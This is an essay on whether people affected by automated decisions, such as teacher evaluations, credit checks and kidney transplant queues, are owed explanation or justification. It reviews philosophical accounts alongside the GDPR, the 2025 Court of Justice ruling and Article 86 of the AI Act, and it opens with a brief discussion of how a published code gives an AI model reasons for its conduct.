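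When a code gives reasons for its norms, the model can cite those reasons too. "You might burn your house down" is a good reason to warn a customer about the heater, whether or not any company has published it. The code may then add very little, like a law against something people already had compelling reasons not to do.

A code can add more when the reasons allow several policies. Suppose a chatbot could reasonably either keep customers' conversations private or pass complaints on to the manufacturer, provided customers know which it does. If its developer publicly promises privacy, customers will rely on that promise when they decide what to write. The chatbot then has a new reason to keep their conversations private, just as drivers in Britain have a reason to keep left because other people expect them to.

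On Raz's account of authority, a code could also help justify what a model does. The code has some authority over what the model should do if the model would respond to the relevant reasons better by following it than by judging each case for itself. This may be so because a model often sees only one conversation and can't check what a user tells it, while the people who write a code can consider many cases and consult those who would be affected. Whether it is true of a particular rule depends on how well its writers have judged those reasons, and a model can't establish that by quoting the rule.

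## Whether people affected by automated decisions are owed explanation or justification

In 2009, as part of an effort to improve its schools, Washington, D.C. introduced a model called IMPACT to identify poorly performing teachers and help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and its developer kept the details secret, so teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain.

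Her question presupposes that nobody can justify a decision without being able to explain it. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about this, and about what institutions owe people affected by automated decisions. Some of them seem to disagree more than they do because they use "explanation" in different senses.

### Explanations that people can use

Bax's question is one of the starting points of Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation*. Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations to look after their interests in institutions that have power over them and that they can't avoid. She calls this *informed self-advocacy*, which includes having a say in the rules, planning one's life around them, and getting mistakes and unfair decisions corrected. Josef K., in Kafka's *The Trial*, can do none of these things because the authorities arrest and execute him without telling him the charge.

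Vredenburgh distinguishes explanations that give a decision-maker's motivating reasons, causes, or normative reasons. To plan, people need to know the rules and the causes that generally help someone satisfy them. To change a rule or contest a decision, they need to know the rule and the main reasons in its favour. So the right to explanation she defends is partly a right to hear a justification, though the reasons needn't be ones that every citizen should accept.

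She argues that it is not enough to have evidence that something has gone wrong. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs he was qualified for, and every employer turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest score, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw that the tests might be discriminatory and filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have a father who is a lawyer, and to see what is wrong with a test, they would need to know why the employer thought it relevant to the job.

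People can often contest decisions without knowing anyone's motivating reasons. An Australian government program looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earns nothing and claims benefits for the other half. The program would assume she earned $1,000 every fortnight, so her benefits would look like overpayments. Once campaigners had publicized the method, people could correct such mistakes without learning anything more about their own cases.

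The main objection is that adequate explanations would be too difficult or expensive to provide. A simple summary of a complex model may be too inaccurate to use, while an accurate account may be too hard to understand, and tailoring an account to each person would be very expensive. Vredenburgh replies that institutions can describe their rules in general terms and provide free experts, like the caseworkers who help people claim benefits. If people still have no chance of understanding how to comply, she thinks that using the system to distribute serious harms or things people are entitled to would violate their right to explanation. She allows vaguer explanations when a system distributes other benefits.

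### Putting justification first

An accurate explanation may not answer the question someone is asking. Gillis and Simons (2019), in *Explanation < Justification*, imagine that a wheel comes off your car and the crash leaves you paralysed. The investigator's report describes the forces on the wheel hub and the molecules of the crash barrier. But you want Ford, which serviced the car last month, to justify how this could have happened.

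They make the same point about an imaginary Facebook tool that lets users change details about themselves and see how their News Feed changes. A user might discover that he sees certain posts because he is a white man from Wisconsin who likes cats. He still wouldn't know why Facebook had chosen to rank posts by engagement, and the tool might satisfy him enough that he stopped asking.

Gillis and Simons care most about accountability. An institution is accountable to someone if it has to justify its conduct to them and may face a sanction if the justification is inadequate. They think institutions should justify automated systems mainly to regulators, because individuals often misunderstand even simple disclosures and because bias may show up only across many decisions. A regulator could ask why a company chose to predict a particular outcome, how it selected the training data, which features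 it left out, and how its staff use the results. Some answers will explain the model, but only as far as the justification requires.

This is a good way to challenge a system's design but less good at catching individual mistakes. Suppose IMPACT had credited a teacher with another teacher's pupils. A regulator who had approved the design might never find out, whereas the teacher would notice at once if she could see her record. The two proposals therefore suit different problems, and an institution could owe both.

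Hadfield, in *Explanation and justification*, returns the focus to the individual but agrees that the individual doesn't want an explanation. If a bank refuses you a loan, "it wasn't profitable to lend to you" is a valid justification under the rules of the market, but "we don't lend to people of your race" and "your loan officer staked your application in a poker game and lost" are not. A scan of the loan officer's brain might reveal what caused the refusal, but a brain region is neither a good nor a bad reason to refuse a loan.

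Hadfield's one exception is that we do want to know about causes when a rule makes them relevant. This exception is broad. A bank might truthfully say that a loan would have been unprofitable when it actually refused the loan because of the applicant's race. To find that out, someone has to investigate what produced the decision.

Some explanations even increase an institution's power over people. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk criticizes *counterfactual explanations*, which tell people what would have changed the result. In her example, a child-protection system might tell parents that they could keep their child by moving house or getting treatment for a mental illness. The parents would have little choice but to obey, even if the advice made no sense to them.

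Pamuk wants officials to justify whole systems to the public, including what a system optimizes and how it distributes benefits and burdens. In March 2025 the US State Department announced that it would use AI to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups and revoke the visas of those it identified. A student might learn from a counterfactual explanation which post led the government to revoke her visa, but the explanation wouldn't address whether the government should revoke visas over posts.

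### Trusting a model that nobody can explain

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, go further. Their argument is roughly this:

1. An adequate explanation of a decision has to give the motivating reasons behind it.
2. Nobody can obtain motivating reasons from an opaque model.
3. A justification needs only normative reasons, which people can find by moral reasoning without understanding how the model works.
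4. So people can trust a reliable model whose decisions are justifiable, even if nobody can explain them.

Babic and colleagues support the second step by criticizing programs such as LIME, which explains an opaque model's decision about one person by fitting a simple linear model to similar cases. Suppose that a bank's model gives applicants a score equal to the square of their income, in units of $10,000. The score rises at a rate of 2 per unit of income for someone with an income of 1, and at a rate of 6 for someone with an income of 3. Each applicant needs a different straight line, so the two will get different accounts of how much income matters. Babic and colleagues call such accounts rationalizations. That seems too harsh when the line fits well, because each applicant learns something true about the effect of a small change in income. But neither learns that the score is the square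 of income, and with a more complex model the line may fit badly.

To support the third step, they point out that we trust paracetamol because of clinical trials and regulators, although scientists don't fully understand how it works. They also compare a model to a trial judge. An appeal court examines the reasons in the judge's written opinion and doesn't try to discover what actually led her to the decision.

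The first step is doubtful, because we can explain a model's output even if the model has no motivating reasons. We can explain a flood by a blocked pipe, and a bank can explain part of a refusal by rerunning the application with a higher income and finding that it is approved.

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, avoids this problem because she accepts that we can partly explain an event by identifying what made a difference to it. She doubts that we can reliably do this for the most complex models, and even when we can, people may need to know more. If an applicant learns that a bank refused her a mortgage because she had never had a long-term loan, she may still want to know whether this mattered because people who have had such loans are more responsible, or just because they tend to be richer. Taylor thinks that a model, like a cloud that rains on you, has no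 reasons for what it does.

She therefore recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes. If the decisions consistently favour the rich or promote racist policies, we can object without knowing why. But she admits it is unclear how well this would serve fairness and individual autonomy, two of the reasons people wanted explanations. Knowing that a bank treats applicants fairly overall doesn't tell the woman how to get a mortgage. Even if the model is like a cloud, the bank's staff may know why they included loan history, and a law could require them to say.

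Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same difficulty. He would restrict fully automated decisions to models simple enough to interpret, and would not automate decisions that depend on predicting what people will do, such as whether a student will drop out. This would protect people from decisions that nobody can explain, but it would sacrifice accuracy wherever complex models predict better. That loss could be serious in medicine, where a better prediction may save someone's life.

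### Tom's place in the queue

Babic and colleagues apply their view to Tom, a patient whom a model has placed low in the queue for a kidney. To justify his position, they would compare him with other patients by need, chance of a successful transplant and expected years of healthy life. They would also consider commitments that we might hold whatever the consequences, such as never taking race into account.

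Babic and colleagues describe an extreme case with fifty healthy Black patients in their twenties and fifty white patients in their fifties who are all in poor health. The white patients fill the first fifty places, and Tom, who is Black, is in place 57. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how this could be justified, though they wonder whether a random procedure might justify even this result. This queue was almost certainly not random. There are about 10²⁹ ways to divide a hundred places equally between two groups, so a fair lottery would put all the white patients first only about once in 10²⁹ draws.

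So people can criticize or defend a distribution without knowing anything about the model. If the patients at the front of the waiting list are those who most need a kidney and would benefit most, a hospital can show this from their medical records.

But a defensible pattern doesn't show that the model ignored Tom's race. Suppose a different queue contains 25 Black and 25 white patients from each of two hospitals, and the four groups are equally suitable for a transplant. The table gives their average places in the queue.

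| | Northern hospital | Southern hospital | Both hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 60.5 | 40.5 | 50.5 |
| White patients | 50.5 | 50.5 | 50.5 |

The model might be moving Black patients down ten places at the northern hospital and up ten at the southern one. An auditor who compared only Black and white patients would find no difference. But if Tom is at the northern hospital, he has lost ten places because of his race, and another patient's gain does not make up for that. The auditor could detect the problem by also comparing hospitals, but the model might treat patients differently according to some further detail. Each finer comparison leaves fewer patients in each group, and a group containing only Tom cannot show a pattern.

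A troubling pattern can also have an innocent cause. Babic and colleagues imagine a flu outbreak in which doctors treat the sickest patients, and Black patients are four times as likely as white patients to be refused treatment. The white patients may be sicker, or doctors may be failing to recognize illness in Black patients. Babic and colleagues say that our verdict may depend on why the imbalance occurs. We need an explanation to find that out.

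The hospital could test whether Tom's recorded race made a difference by changing it and running the model again, without needing to understand how the model works. If he moved from place 57 to place 47, the hospital would have found that his place depended on a forbidden ground. If he stayed at 57, the model might still be relying on something closely connected with race, such as his postcode, and the hospital would have to find out what the postcode contributed.

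American laboratories commonly estimated kidney function with a formula that multiplied a Black patient's result by about 1.16, which made the kidneys look healthier. Patients who aren't on dialysis start to gain waiting time for a transplant only when their result falls to 20 or below. A white patient with a result of 18 would qualify, but a Black patient with the same blood test, age and sex would get 20.9 and would not. Because anyone could read the formula, the national transplant network was able in 2023 to make hospitals identify the patients whom the formula had delayed and restore their waiting time. If an opaque model had learned the same adjustment, doctors might have noticed that Black patients waited longer, but they wouldn't have known from this which patients to compensate or by how much.

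Does Tom have a complaint if he belonged in place 57 on medical grounds anyway? Gardner and his critics disputed the same question about Constable Dadson. But a norm against using race applies to the grounds of a decision as well as its result, so medical reasons that would have supported the ranking can't show that the hospital complied with the norm. Babic and colleagues recognize a similar limit in a footnote, allowing that an appeal court would want to know if the trial judge had taken a bribe.

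Their conclusion is therefore too strong. People can justify a distribution without explaining the model, but they can't show that a decision complied with a ban on using certain grounds without knowing something about what produced it. A weaker and more plausible conclusion is that we can trust an opaque model if it is reliable, its results are defensible, and testing gives us good reason to think that forbidden grounds made no difference.

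### What European law requires

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Organizations may make such decisions only if a contract requires it, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. Where they rely on a contract or consent, the person has the right to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Gillis and Simons cite official guidance that a human's involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if that human has the authority and competence to change it.

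Article 15 gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and about their significance and likely consequences. Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to explanation. The EU's Court of Justice settled the main point in February 2025 (Case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated the customer a poor risk.

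The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. It might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is the kind of counterfactual explanation that Pamuk criticizes. The court linked the right to explanation to the right to contest, since people can't effectively challenge a decision they don't understand. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

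Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers many decisions that people make with the help of AI, as well as fully automated ones. It applies to most of the uses that the act lists as high-risk, in fields such as employment, education and essential services. A person significantly and adversely affected by such a decision can require the organization using the system to explain the main elements of the decision and the system's role in it.

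| Source of law | Explanation | Justification | Chance to contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Yes | No | No, but the information may help |
| GDPR, Article 22 | No | No | Yes, for decisions based on a contract or consent |
| Case C-203/22 | Yes, in an intelligible form | No | The explanation must make contesting possible |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes | No | No, but the explanation may help |

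It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. The original date was 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the listed high-risk systems, which are the ones Article 86 covers. But the European Commission had proposed postponing only the rules that classify high-risk systems and the duties attached to them, which are in a different chapter from Article 86. If the final text follows that approach, the right may formally apply already, though it is hard to see how anyone could rely on it before the classification rules take effect. The Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, but these were still under negotiation according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters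 into force, amending the AI Act*.

None of these provisions requires an organization to show the person affected that its decision was right. Article 35 of the GDPR comes closer by requiring organizations to assess high-risk uses of personal data in advance, including whether they are proportionate to their purpose. Gillis and Simons value such assessments because regulators can use them to make institutions defend their choices.

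If Tom lived in the EU, discrimination law might help him more. Under a 2000 directive that covers healthcare, once a patient establishes facts from which a court may presume racial discrimination, the hospital has to prove that it did not discriminate. It would struggle to do so if it had bought a model that nobody could explain and had never tested how race affected the rankings.
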